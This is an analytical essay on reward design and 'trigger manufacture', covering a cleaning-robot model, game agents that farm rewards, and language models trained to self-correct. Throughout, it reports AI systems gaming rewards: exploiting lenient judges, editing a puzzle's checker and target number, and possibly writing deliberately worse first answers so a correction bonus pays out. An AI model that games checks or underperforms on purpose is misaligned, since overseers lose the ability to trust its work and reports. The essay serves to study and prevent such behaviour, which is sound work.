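A spill shortens the robot's wait for the next mess. If messes come at nine steps out of ten, the next one is on average about 1.1 steps away, and a spill brings it forward by only a tenth of a step, so spilling is worthwhile only if the net pay is very high. If messes come once in a hundred steps, a spill saves 99 steps of waiting. As p approaches zero, waiting earns almost nothing, and the robot spills whenever N exceeds c, the cost of the spill itself.

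Many of the events that people most want handled well, such as fires and break-ins, are rare, and designers tend to attach large rewards to handling them because an agent has so few chances to earn any. Both the rarity and the large reward give the agent more reason to cause the event. Successful prevention does too, because it makes the event rarer. If the owner repairs the pipes and p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the waiting robot's reward at R = 10 drops from 0.64 to 0.07 per step, while the spilling robot still earns 3.

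The robot also has less reason to guard against messes when they are rare, because guarding loses it g at every step to prevent something that seldom happens. At p = 0.01, guarding is worthwhile only if the robot would lose more than 101 from a mess.

### When both actions are free

The robot prefers waiting only because its other two actions have costs. With c = g = 1 and p = 0.1, it waits for any N between −11 and 1.22. If both costs fall to 0.01, it waits only between −0.11 and 0.012. If both are zero, it guards at any negative N, spills at any positive N, and is indifferent at N = 0.

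This case is extreme for a physical robot but ordinary for software. A program that answers support tickets might be able to open or delete a ticket with almost no effort. Its designer would have to set R to exactly k + d, since a small error would lead the program to either suppress tickets or invent them, depending on the direction of the error.

Real messes also differ, so N varies from one mess to another. Suppose that at R = 4 the robot can choose what it spills, and that crumbs take an effort of 0.5 instead of 2. Spilling crumbs then gives a net reward of 2.5, and the spilling robot averages 0.75 per step, while waiting for natural messes still averages 0.09. So a reward that is safe when all messes are alike can fail once the robot chooses which messes to make, just as choosing easy messes let it raise its conditional score.

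### The path from decision to trigger to reward

The two-state model gives exact answers because every number in it is known. Researchers at DeepMind and several universities have developed a more general test that needs only the situation's causal structure. They draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent utilities (the quantities whose sum the agent maximises), and the rest represent other facts about the world.

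Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, observe that an agent has a reason to control a variable only if controlling it is both possible and useful. Their example is a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a reason to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but this decision can't influence it.

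*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that a diagram admits an incentive to control a variable X if and only if arrows lead from the decision to X and from X onwards to a utility. For the cleaning robot, X is the mess. A single decision node can stand for the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process, so the result also applies to a robot that acts many times.

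If either half of the path is missing, the incentive is impossible whatever the numbers are. In non-vacuous synthesis, for instance, no arrow led from the system to the requests. Similarly, the agent in *The Vacuum World*, a program for the textbook vacuum-cleaner exercise, has no way to make dirt. It gets 100 points for each piece of dirt it sucks up and loses 1 point per step, but its only actions are to suck, move forward, turn and shut off. If a programmer added an action that dropped fresh dirt, the agent could earn 98 points each time it dropped dirt and sucked it up.

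The path permits an incentive, but its direction and strength depend on the numbers. The formal definition compares the expected utility of the robot's best action with the expected utility when that action and its cost stay the same but the mess is whatever some other action would have produced. If the two differ, in either direction, the robot has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on the mess.

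The following table does this for a robot that makes one choice on a clean floor and then cleans up any mess, with p = 0.1 and c = g = 1.

| N | Best action | Expected utility | Utility if the mess were changed | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | spill | 6 | −1, with no mess | yes |
| 1 | wait | 0.1 | 1, with a certain mess | yes |
| 0 | wait | 0 | 0, either way | no |
| −20 | guard | −1 | −21, with a certain mess | yes |

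All four rows have the same diagram. In this technical sense, the robot has an incentive to control the mess whenever N differs from zero, even in the second row, where it neither causes nor prevents messes because the drawbacks of acting outweigh the benefit. Everitt and colleagues say a diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers compatible with the arrows produces one. They note that this criterion can't be used for comparisons, such as which of two incentives is stronger.

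For a designer who adds a non-vacuity requirement, the more important limitation is that the diagram already had a path from messes to the robot's utility. Even with no reward for cleaning, a mess affects utility through the effort and the penalty, so N is −3 in the running example. Adding R = 10 raises N to 7, so the robot now benefits from messes, but the diagram gains no new path. A designer can therefore use the diagram to rule out trigger manufacture, but needs an estimate of N to tell manufacture from avoidance.

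The criterion also leaves out side effects. A robot might knock over bins because it gets more reward by hurrying between rooms. If the spilled rubbish doesn't affect its reward, the robot has no incentive to spill it in this sense, even though its hurrying causes the spill.

### How far ahead the robot looks

The robot loses c when it spills and gets its reward a step later, so a robot that ignored the future would never spill. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the path criterion to each step of a task and prove the general version of this. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards, while an agent that optimises only the reward of its current step has no incentive to control anything beyond that step. The second kind of agent would not spill even if N were 1,000, and it would not guard however harmful the mess,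 because the benefits of both arrive later.

Making the robot partly short-sighted does surprisingly little to stop it from spilling. If it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, it spills when N exceeds c(1 + γp)/(γ(1 − p)). With p = 0.1 and c = 1, this threshold is 1.22 without discounting, 1.35 if γ is 0.9, and 2.33 if γ is 0.5. At N = 7, the robot stops spilling only when γ drops below about 0.16, which would make it useless for almost any task that takes more than a few steps.

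### A learner that has never spilled

So far the robot has had the best policy from the start, but a learning robot must find it. Dewanto and colleagues describe Q-learning, a standard method in which the learner keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it corrects only the estimate for the action it has just taken. If the robot never spills, its estimate for spilling stays at its starting value, even if R is raised from 10 to 1,000.

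This protection is weaker than it seems, because the robot learns most of what it needs from natural messes. At R = 10, a robot that has only ever waited learns that a dirty floor is worth 6.36 more than a clean one, and that its average reward is 0.64 per step. One accidental spill brings a penalty of 1 and leaves the floor dirty, which gives spilling an advantage over waiting of 6.36 − 1 − 0.64, or about 4.7. If the robot's initial estimate for spilling was no lower than its estimate for waiting, a single spill is enough to make spilling look like the better action.

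Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can take much longer. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports an experiment with three actions in which the learner initially chose a poor one 94% of the time. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the learner was close to optimal after 100 iterations. When those two probabilities were swapped, it first shifted towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. A robot that seldom spills and sometimes waits could get stuck on waiting in the same way.

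A designer shouldn't count on that, because slow escape from a bad habit is a defect in the learning method that researchers are working to remove. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) trace the delay to poor actions, which can reinforce the current habit and make the best action even less likely. They propose giving more weight to results that are both better than expected and improbable under the current policy. In a limiting version of their method, the bound on escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial ratio of probabilities. This kind of improvement helps a robot find good policies, but it also helps the robot learn to spill.

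### Evidence from language models

Experiments on reward hacking in language models show how much the first tries matter. Most of the exploits in these experiments are faulty answers rather than manufactured triggers, but a model can learn either kind only if it produces the behavior and gets rewarded for it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening bracket. For each type of worthless answer, they defined exposure as the rate at which the untrained model gave it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. Without intervention, the model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses and learned no exploit in 300 training steps, so they planted worthless answers in its earlier fine-tuning data. The model then learned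 to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six of those runs.

Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where honest answers were seldom rewarded. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a success counts for more when it is rare. The mechanism differs from the robot's, but the pattern is similar to what happens when natural messes are rare. In both cases, cheating adds the most reward when honest behavior earns little.

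Examples in the training data can teach a learner what it would otherwise have to discover by exploring. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checked the answer, and let them edit both. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Two of the larger models then cheated in 80 to 90% of cases at their peak, although another of similar size hardly ever did.

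One of the two models that had discovered cheating without help did something close to choosing its own problem to solve. When it cheated, it changed the puzzle's target number to one that its expression could reach.

How soon an exploit takes over is harder to predict. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding tasks and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach cheating on half its attempts. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected how long this took. This is compatible with the result on exposure, which compares exploits within one run, because Deng and colleagues compare different training set-ups. A robot that spills once in 10,000 steps may therefore be safe under one training schedule but not another.

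Language models may also need less trial and error than a robot that starts from nothing, since their training text includes a great deal about how people get around rules. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) placed a model in simulations of real regulations with later corrections removed. They rewarded it for good outcomes under the rules and never told it to look for loopholes. After this training, the model found strategies matching 61% of the corrections. Repeated sampling from the model before this training, with the same number of attempts, matched 54%, so the model could already produce most of these strategies before it received any reward.

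### Removing the spill action

A designer might respond by removing spilling from the robot's options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates 2022 results by Skalse and colleagues that indicate how much restricting the options can help. Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. For a finite list of policies, barring a degenerate case, the designer can always find a non-trivial reward that differs from the true one and is unhackable with respect to it. But for a rich set of policies that includes small random variations, every non-trivial unhackable reward ranks the policies exactly as the true one does.

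Suppose the robot's owner prefers guarding to waiting and waiting to spilling, while the designer's reward is equal for guarding and waiting and lowest for spilling. The two rankings never conflict on these three policies. They do conflict if we add a robot that guards but spills once in a million steps, because the owner prefers it to a robot that only waits, but the designer's reward is higher for the one that only waits.

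Without the spill action, the robot can still guard, wait, or mix the two at random in any proportion. If N is positive, it earns more by waiting than by guarding, even when guarding carries no penalty. It can learn this just by locking the cupboard a few times and finding that it earns less when there are no messes to clean.

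## Have agents in games and simulations produced the events they were paid to handle?

The cleaning robot in the two-state model could spill paint, leave the paint cupboard unlocked, or just clean up whatever appeared. Trained agents have done something like each of these in games and simulations, but only some of the cases are evidence of trigger manufacture. I sort them into three grades:

- The agent caused the trigger. Without its actions, the trigger would have occurred less often or not at all.
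- The agent kept the source alive. Triggers came by themselves, but the agent passed up a chance to stop them.
- The agent only collected. Triggers came back whatever it did, and it stayed where it could respond to many of them.

An agent manufactures a trigger in the full sense only if it causes the event it is rewarded for responding to. It also matters whether the agent did so because of that reward, since it can cause such an event by accident.

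### Sparing an enemy to hit it again

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. To guide learning, the designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. One race, the Protoss, has shields that grow back. In an account collected in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped develop the challenge, says the agents repeatedly let Protoss shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the units when they could.

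Suppose a unit has 50 shield points and 100 hit points. Agents that kill it straight away do 150 points of damage. If they first break the shield and let it grow back ten times, they do 650.

The game restored the enemy's shields, and these agents let that continue by holding back the attack that would have killed the enemy. The robot that leaves the cupboard unlocked does much the same, though locking the cupboard was only a precaution, while killing the enemy was the goal of the battle.

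Samvelyan doesn't say how many policies did this or how much extra reward they earned. But he is describing agents that he and his colleagues trained, and the behaviour was enough of a problem that they patched it.

### Getting hurt in order to heal

A better-documented case comes from Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player's creatures battle wild creatures and those of other trainers. Creatures lose hit points in battle and regain them from potions, from some moves, or at buildings called Pokémon Centers. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game and rewarded them for healing, among other things. Whenever hit points rose, the agent received

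2.5 × the sum, over its creatures, of (hit points after − hit points before) / maximum hit points.

The agent lost no reward when hit points fell, so it earned nearly 2.5 whenever a creature went from almost no health to full health, no matter how the creature had been hurt. Winning a trainer battle or completing a step of the story earned 2, and each newly visited square of the map earned 0.005, so one full recovery was worth about 500 new squares.

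Pleines and colleagues repeated the training without the healing reward and varied which creature the agent started with. They ran each version five times and compared the agents' play with 30 playthroughs by skilled human players.

| Starting creature | Healing reward | Average number of heals | Reached Cerulean City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbasaur | yes | 399 | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | no | 9 | 26% |
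| Charmander | yes | 26 | 53% |
| Charmander | no | 3 | 88% |
| Squirtle | yes | 13 | 85% |
| Squirtle | no | 1 | 91% |
| Human players | – | 23 | 100% |

The agents that started with Bulbasaur played normally at first. They beat the first gym leader in 95% of episodes and nearly always reached the next stage, a cave called Mt. Moon, but none got to the city on the other side. In the cave they fought wild bats called Zubats. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains the opponent's health and adds it to their own, so the two could keep draining each other almost indefinitely. Each time Bulbasaur recovered health, the agent earned a reward. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center, where healing it earned another reward.

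Other agents did something similar near their home town. When agents started with Charmander, had an added memory, or could freely choose their starting creature, at least one run in five produced an agent that fought wild creatures there and then had the player's mother heal its own creatures.

Pleines and colleagues counted heals but not damage, so there is only indirect evidence on whether the agents sought damage in order to heal it. A creature at full health can't be healed, so most of the 399 heals must have followed some loss of health. Levelling up also raises hit points, but the strongest creature in these parties averaged only about level 21, so this explains few of the heals. The agents could also have run away from wild creatures, and they often did when Pleines and colleagues removed the reward for gaining levels.

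However, the number of heals doesn't measure how much health each one restored, and an agent that never heals can still get badly hurt. Without the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agents' whole party fainted ten times per episode on average, compared with about eight times with it. The figures therefore don't show that the healing reward increased total damage nearly as much as it increased the number of heals.

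I grade this as probable manufacture. The Zubats appeared at random, but the agent chose to stay and fight, and each fight brought more damage for it to heal. Injury had almost no downside for the agent, so it had little reason to avoid it, as the two-state model predicts. The agent also had plenty of time to repeat the cycle, because an episode started with 10,240 steps and grew by 2,048 with each completed event. People needed about 17,000 steps to finish the whole section of the game.

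The designers couldn't just drop the healing reward, because it did some good. Without it, agents stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, which also serve as restart points, so after fainting they had to walk back from home. With Squirtle, slightly more agents reached Cerulean City without the reward, but only 7% then beat the city's gym leader, compared with 27% with it.

A later project on the same game, *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), gave no reward for healing, so it neither confirms nor fixes the healing exploit. It trained agents only on the opening tasks of leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning the first battle against a rival. Its early agents found a simpler exploit, pacing between two squares to collect small rewards for movement. After the project added penalties for revisiting squares and repeating patterns of button presses, the share of episodes with such loops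 fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. But it defined loops by much the same signals it penalised, so the drop partly measures how well agents learned to avoid detection.

PokeRL also gives an agent 10 points for starting a battle, whether or not it then fights well. This is fairly safe here because the exploration task ends when the agent reaches the grass, and the battle task begins with the battle already under way. In a longer game, the same reward would encourage the agent to seek out battles.

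### A bicycle that rode in circles and creatures that ate their young

Rewarding recovery without penalizing the loss is an old mistake. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Later papers on reward design report that an agent rewarded for progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away, rode in loops and collected the reward on each approach. If each metre of progress earns 1, riding 20 metres away and 20 metres back earns 20 and leaves the bicycle where it started. Subtracting 1 for each metre ridden away would bring the loop's total reward to zero, and potential-based shaping is built on this idea.

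If we treat distance from the goal as the trigger and closing it as the response, the agent clearly caused the trigger, because only the agent moved the bicycle. The evidence is weaker than the grade suggests, though, because the short retellings include no loop counts and no comparison with a penalised agent. Distance is also an unusual trigger. The bicycle started some distance from the goal, and that distance grew only when the agent rode away, so the agent never had to choose between waiting for more distance and creating it.

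People often say that the creatures in PolyWorld, a simulated ecosystem from the 1990s, bred offspring in order to eat them, but Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* gives a more complicated account. The creatures have evolving neural networks. They spend energy on everything they do and regain it by eating food that grows in their world or the bodies of dead creatures. In early versions, newborns came with energy that their parents didn't have to provide, so a birth followed by a death produced free food.

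Populations that hardly moved soon evolved. Their members mated with each other, killed each other and ate the dead, and Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals". To test whether they stayed put for the food, he made dead creatures leave none. The same kind of population still evolved, so he concluded that the main advantage of staying put was a ready supply of mates.

On a later web page, *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger emphasizes food more. He writes that children became "an excellent energy source", and that the static cannibal populations never returned once parents had to give up some of their own energy to their offspring, though his original paper reports occasional flare-ups near the corners of the world. This change can't show which of the two explanations is right, because it removed the free food and also made parents lose energy every time they mated. That loss would hurt a population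 that lived by constant mating even if nobody ate the children.

The test without food is better evidence because it changed only one of the two benefits. It shows that these populations could evolve without eating their dead, but the food may still have made a difference when it was available. So the creatures produced food by breeding, but PolyWorld is poor evidence that they bred to get it. The simulator also didn't train them with a reward in the usual sense. Until a population could sustain itself, the program chose parents using a score that counted both eating and mating. After that, only survival and reproduction mattered.

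### Collecting what comes back by itself

In the best-known case of reward hacking in games, the agent did not cause the events it was rewarded for responding to. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there indefinitely, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average.

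The boat responded to targets that the game supplied. It could not make extra ones, and they would have kept coming back even if it had left the lagoon. It was like the cleaning robot parking itself under a dripping tap that it couldn't turn off. The reward was certainly wrong, since the designers wanted a race and the boat went in circles, but correcting the boat's influence on the targets would have changed nothing.

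Agents behaved similarly in NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Winning is so rare that designers usually train agents on the game score, which counts kills, gold and depth. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters instead of going deeper. These agents also did not produce the events they were rewarded for handling, since monsters kept arriving without their help.

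Peter Whidden's early Pokémon agent did the same with a reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. It stopped in its home town near some animated water and flowers, because their changing combinations kept counting as new. Whidden fixed this by requiring screens to differ more before the agent earned a reward. That works well when the false novelty comes from the scenery, but an agent that could create its own novelty might make larger changes to meet the new threshold.

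One NetHack agent produced the event its reward depended on, although its task didn't require it to respond to that event. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Instead, the agent looked for a yellow mold on the first level, killed it and ate it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations that make the monsters on the screen keep changing appearance. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the task counted as complete. The agent succeeded this way in 40% of attempts.

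In this case the agent faked a result rather than manufacturing a trigger, but the case shows that an agent can learn a long and unlikely route to the event it needs. Earlier methods had not found that route. The researchers suspected that their method found it because it used a language model's estimates of progress to guide exploration. If so, better exploration exposed a flaw that weaker agents had missed.

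When a trigger only brings danger, training can push an agent to prevent it rather than cause it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent sometimes moved so that the imitation monsters never fired, instead of learning to dodge their fireballs, and it could make a fireball disappear as it formed. It avoided the trigger by exploiting a flaw in the imitation, and the trick doesn't work in the real game.

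### What a direct experiment would measure

The Pokémon runs come closest to a fair test because damage occurs naturally, the agent can bring more on itself, and the researchers switched the healing reward on and off. However, the runs lack a measure of the damage. Bacchiani's FrozenLake experiment had an exact trigger and a temporal-logic rule, but the trigger did not occur naturally. A direct experiment would combine the two designs, with triggers that occur naturally, a way for the agent to cause more of them, and a reward the experimenter can vary.

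The two-state cleaning task would be enough, provided that locking the cupboard is free. After training, the experimenter could measure each grade separately:

- To measure causing, run the same policy with its spill action disabled and see how many fewer messes occur.
- To measure keeping the source alive, count how often the agent leaves the cupboard unlocked, and compare this with an agent that earns nothing for cleaning.
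- To measure collecting, let messes appear more often in one room and see how much time the agent spends there.

The experiment should test rewards above and below the level at which the two-state model predicts that spilling starts to benefit the agent. If agents start spilling near that level, the model predicts learned behaviour well. If they start only at much higher rewards, or only in some runs, the experimenter could force a few spills early in training to see whether the agents had never discovered the benefit. The Pokémon results suggest that discovery would vary a lot between runs, since agents given the same rewards learned to farm heals near home in only some runs.

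The experiment should also compare ways of turning the rule into a reward. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024), for example, rewards progress around a cycle in the automaton that tracks the task, but rewards each step of the cycle only once per visit to an accepting state. This prevents an agent from repeating a single step for more reward, but the agent might still be able to repeat the whole cycle. If the rule requires that messes keep occurring and that the agent clean them up, the agent could complete a cycle by spilling something and cleaning it up.

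An easier first step would be to repeat the Pokémon comparison while recording the damage taken and how often agents stay in fights with wild creatures when they could try to run. If the healing reward increased both, that would show that the agents sought out injuries, and didn't just become more likely to treat the ones they had.

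## Does paying a language model to correct or report its mistakes teach it to make them?

A language model can earn a reward for correcting a mistake only after making one, just as the Pokémon agents could earn the healing reward only after losing health. A bonus for corrections might therefore teach a model to answer wrongly first and then fix the answer.

Researchers still have a good reason to offer the bonus, because language models are often bad at checking their own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and then check each solution for errors. The model got 52.6% of the problems right before checking and 41.4% after. It had corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones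 on 15.8%.

### Two attempts and a bonus

Kumar and colleagues' training method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, the model receives an instruction saying that there might be an error in the solution. The wording is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether to change anything.

The first and second answers earn rewards r₁ and r₂, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). In both main experiments α was 10, so correcting a wrong answer earned a bonus of 10, and changing a right answer to a wrong one lost 10.

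The bonus is meant to counter a mild form of trigger avoidance. A model can do well on the training problems by learning to correct itself, or by learning to give its best answer first and then repeat it. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts, the model learned to do the second and soon stopped changing its answers. Making fewer mistakes is good, but the model will still make some on new problems, and it will have had little practice at fixing them.

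So SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. That way the model still makes its usual errors, which are natural triggers, and practises correcting them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds the bonus.

### When a planted mistake pays

Whether the bonus encourages mistakes depends on which text it reinforces. If later reward has weight γ in the first attempt's return, that return is r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)].

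| First answer, second answer | Return to the first attempt | γ = 0, α = 10 | γ = 0.8, α = 1 | γ = 1, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1 + γ | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| wrong, right | γ(1 + α) | 0 | 1.6 | 11 |
| right, wrong | 1 − γα | 1 | 0.2 | −9 |
| wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second answer is sure to be right, a deliberate error on the first attempt earns more total reward when γ(1 + α) exceeds 1 + γ, which simplifies to γα > 1. The model loses 1 on the first attempt and gains a bonus worth γα, much as the cleaning robot loses something by making a spill and gains the net reward for a mess. A deliberate error can raise the expected reward even if the second answer might be wrong. With γ = 1 and α = 10, it does so as long as the model then gets the second answer right more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

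After SCoRe training, the model answered 58.6% of the MATH problems correctly on both attempts, corrected a wrong first answer on 5.8%, and replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one on 1.4%. With γ = 1, these results would give an average return of about 1.7 per problem. If the model had instead deliberately given a wrong first answer to every problem it got right twice, and then corrected it, the average would have been about 7.0.

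Kumar and colleagues set γ to 0 in their main experiments, so the first attempt earns 1 for being right and nothing else, and the bonus never reinforces a mistake. When the model writes its second answer, r₁ is already fixed, so a right second answer is worth 11 more than a wrong one whatever r₁ was. On average, the bonus then has the same effect as multiplying the reward for the second answer by 11.

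One network writes both answers, so training it on second attempts could still change its first attempts as a side effect. The formula can't rule this out, so we have to look at the results.

### What happened to first answers

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming problems and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding tasks.

| Test | First answers right, before and after | Second answers right, before and after |
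|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.6% → 60.0% | 41.4% → 64.4% |
| HumanEval | 53.7% → 52.4% | 56.7% → 64.6% |

The drop on HumanEval amounts to two tasks, too few to mean much. A better test is to remove only the bonus from the method. On MATH, first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus, while second answers were right 64.4% of the time with it and 62.6% without it. So the bonus improved corrections and did no visible harm to first answers. Models trained on single attempts gave slightly better first answers, at 61.8%, but their second answers were less accurate than their first.

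Kumar and colleagues also tried letting later reward reach the first attempt, with γ = 0.8 and α = 1. The model stopped correcting itself, as it had under ordinary training. But γα was only 0.8 in this test, so the model had no reason to plant an error. As the table shows, being right twice earned 1.8 and a planted error earned 1.6. The result is therefore not evidence that planted errors are harmless. With the same γ and the main experiments' α of 10, being right twice would still have earned 1.8, but a planted error would have earned 8.8. Kumar and colleagues report no run with that combination.

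### Which text gets the credit

Most later methods also keep the reward for a correction away from the mistake, though they do it in several ways.

The simplest way to avoid teaching the model to make mistakes is to train only on text that it writes after the mistake. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second try succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collects wrong answers in a pool during ordinary training. After every five training steps, the model analyses and corrects some of them, and only the analysis is rewarded. The wrong answer is by then part of the prompt. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 64.8% on five mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 62.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

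Two methods follow the same principle with fixed examples. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) shows the model a response that begins with an error and trains it only on the continuation that recovers, so that it does not learn to imitate the error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) does the same for a single wrong step, training the model to prefer correcting the step over carrying on.

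Another approach is to score each piece of text separately. One version of the method in *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each solution 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and each self-check 1 or −1 depending on whether it judges the solution correctly. A wrong solution therefore scores −1 even if the model then corrects it. The other version scores the whole sequence by its last solution. Planting an error and then correcting it earns the same reward as answering correctly the first time, so the model has no reason to prefer either.

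*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses SCoRe's bonus but lets the model revise only when it has judged its own answer to be wrong. This makes γ, the weight on later rewards, matter more, because a right first answer now ends the exchange, with 1 earned for the answer and 1 for the correct self-check. A wrong first answer earns nothing, but the self-check can then earn 1 and the revised answer 1 + α. If later rewards counted in full towards the first answer, a deliberate error could therefore earn more than a right answer for any α above zero. Jiang and colleagues set γ to zero, which they found crucial for stable training. With this training, a small Qwen model's first answers on MATH problems improved from 53.2% to 62.2% correct, slightly more than the 61.6% it reached when trained on single attempts.

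Some recent methods apply the reward for a revision to the initial answer as well. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a second training stage that combines rewards for format, the final answer and the revision, and trains the model on the full sequence, including the initial answer. The revision reward is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer and zero when it leaves a right one unchanged. As written, this stage gives a higher reward for deliberately making an error and then correcting it than for answering correctly the first time, and it has no term that rewards a correct first answer.

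*M3-AD* (2026), a method for spotting defects in industrial products, also gives a positive reflection reward only when the model corrects a wrong first prediction. The model receives a small penalty if it reflects on a right prediction and keeps it. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, first trains only the revision, treating the first draft as given. A later stage trains both, and the method allows an extra reward when the second draft improves on the first. If the designers use that reward in the later stage, they face the same choice of weights as SCoRe's designers.

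### Reports of worse first answers

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters to write short programs and then revise them, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. They warn that a model rewarded only for the increase in score from the first program to the second may intentionally write a worse first program to make that increase larger.

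Their remedy adds a weighted reward for the first program, so the exchange earns a total of w·r₁ + (r₂ − r₁), and both programs share credit for that total. (They write γ for the weight w, but it serves a different purpose from SCoRe's γ.) In the table, each program is either right or wrong.

| First program, second program | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
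| wrong, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right, wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cho and colleagues chose w = 0.5 and report that first programs improved along with the revisions, even though planting an error and then fixing it earns twice as much reward as being right both times. This is probably because small models are bad at revising. Suppose a model keeps a right program with probability k and fixes a wrong one with probability f. A right first program then earns more on average if k − f is greater than 1 − w. When Cho and colleagues prompted an untrained Qwen model to revise its work, k was about 0.99 and f about 0.02. With w = 0.5, that model earns far more by getting the first program right. With w = 0, a wrong first program never earns less on average, however the model revises.

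The protection at w = 0.5 therefore depends on the model being poor at corrections, which the training is meant to change. The protection disappears once f comes within about half of k. Planted errors may reach that point much sooner than honest ones, because a model that already knows the right program can easily repair a fault it introduced.

SCoRe's safeguard, which keeps first answers close to the original model's, can also fail in small models. When Cho and colleagues used it on one, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They suspect this happened because the model's second answer was usually almost a copy of its first, so keeping the first from changing also kept the second from changing.

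Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) come closest to reporting deliberate error, in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They train a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge whether the opposing argument reached the right answer, and then answer again. They warn that a model could make its first answer worse to have something to correct, and write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but they give no figures.

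Under their main reward, planting an error and then correcting it can earn as much as answering correctly throughout, but no more. The exchange earns 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right ruling and 1 for a right final answer, which doubles to 2 if both the first answer and the opposing one were wrong. Being right throughout therefore earns 2.4. A wrong first answer followed by a right ruling and a right final answer also earns 2.4 if the opposing answer was wrong, but only 1.4 if it was right. Under this reward, Qwen3-8B's average first-answer accuracy across nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6%.

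One of their variants does give a higher average reward for planting an error than for being right throughout, although they don't present it as a test of whether the model learns to plant errors. It gives only 0.5 for a right first answer and adds 0.3 for a correction that the model makes itself. The model then receives 1.9 for being right throughout and 2.7 for a planted error if the opposing argument is wrong. In training, the opposing argument reached the right answer after 38% of wrong first answers, so a planted error would average about 2.2. Yet after 150 training steps, the model's first answers were right 70.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% under the main reward and 69.1% when only the first answer was rewarded.

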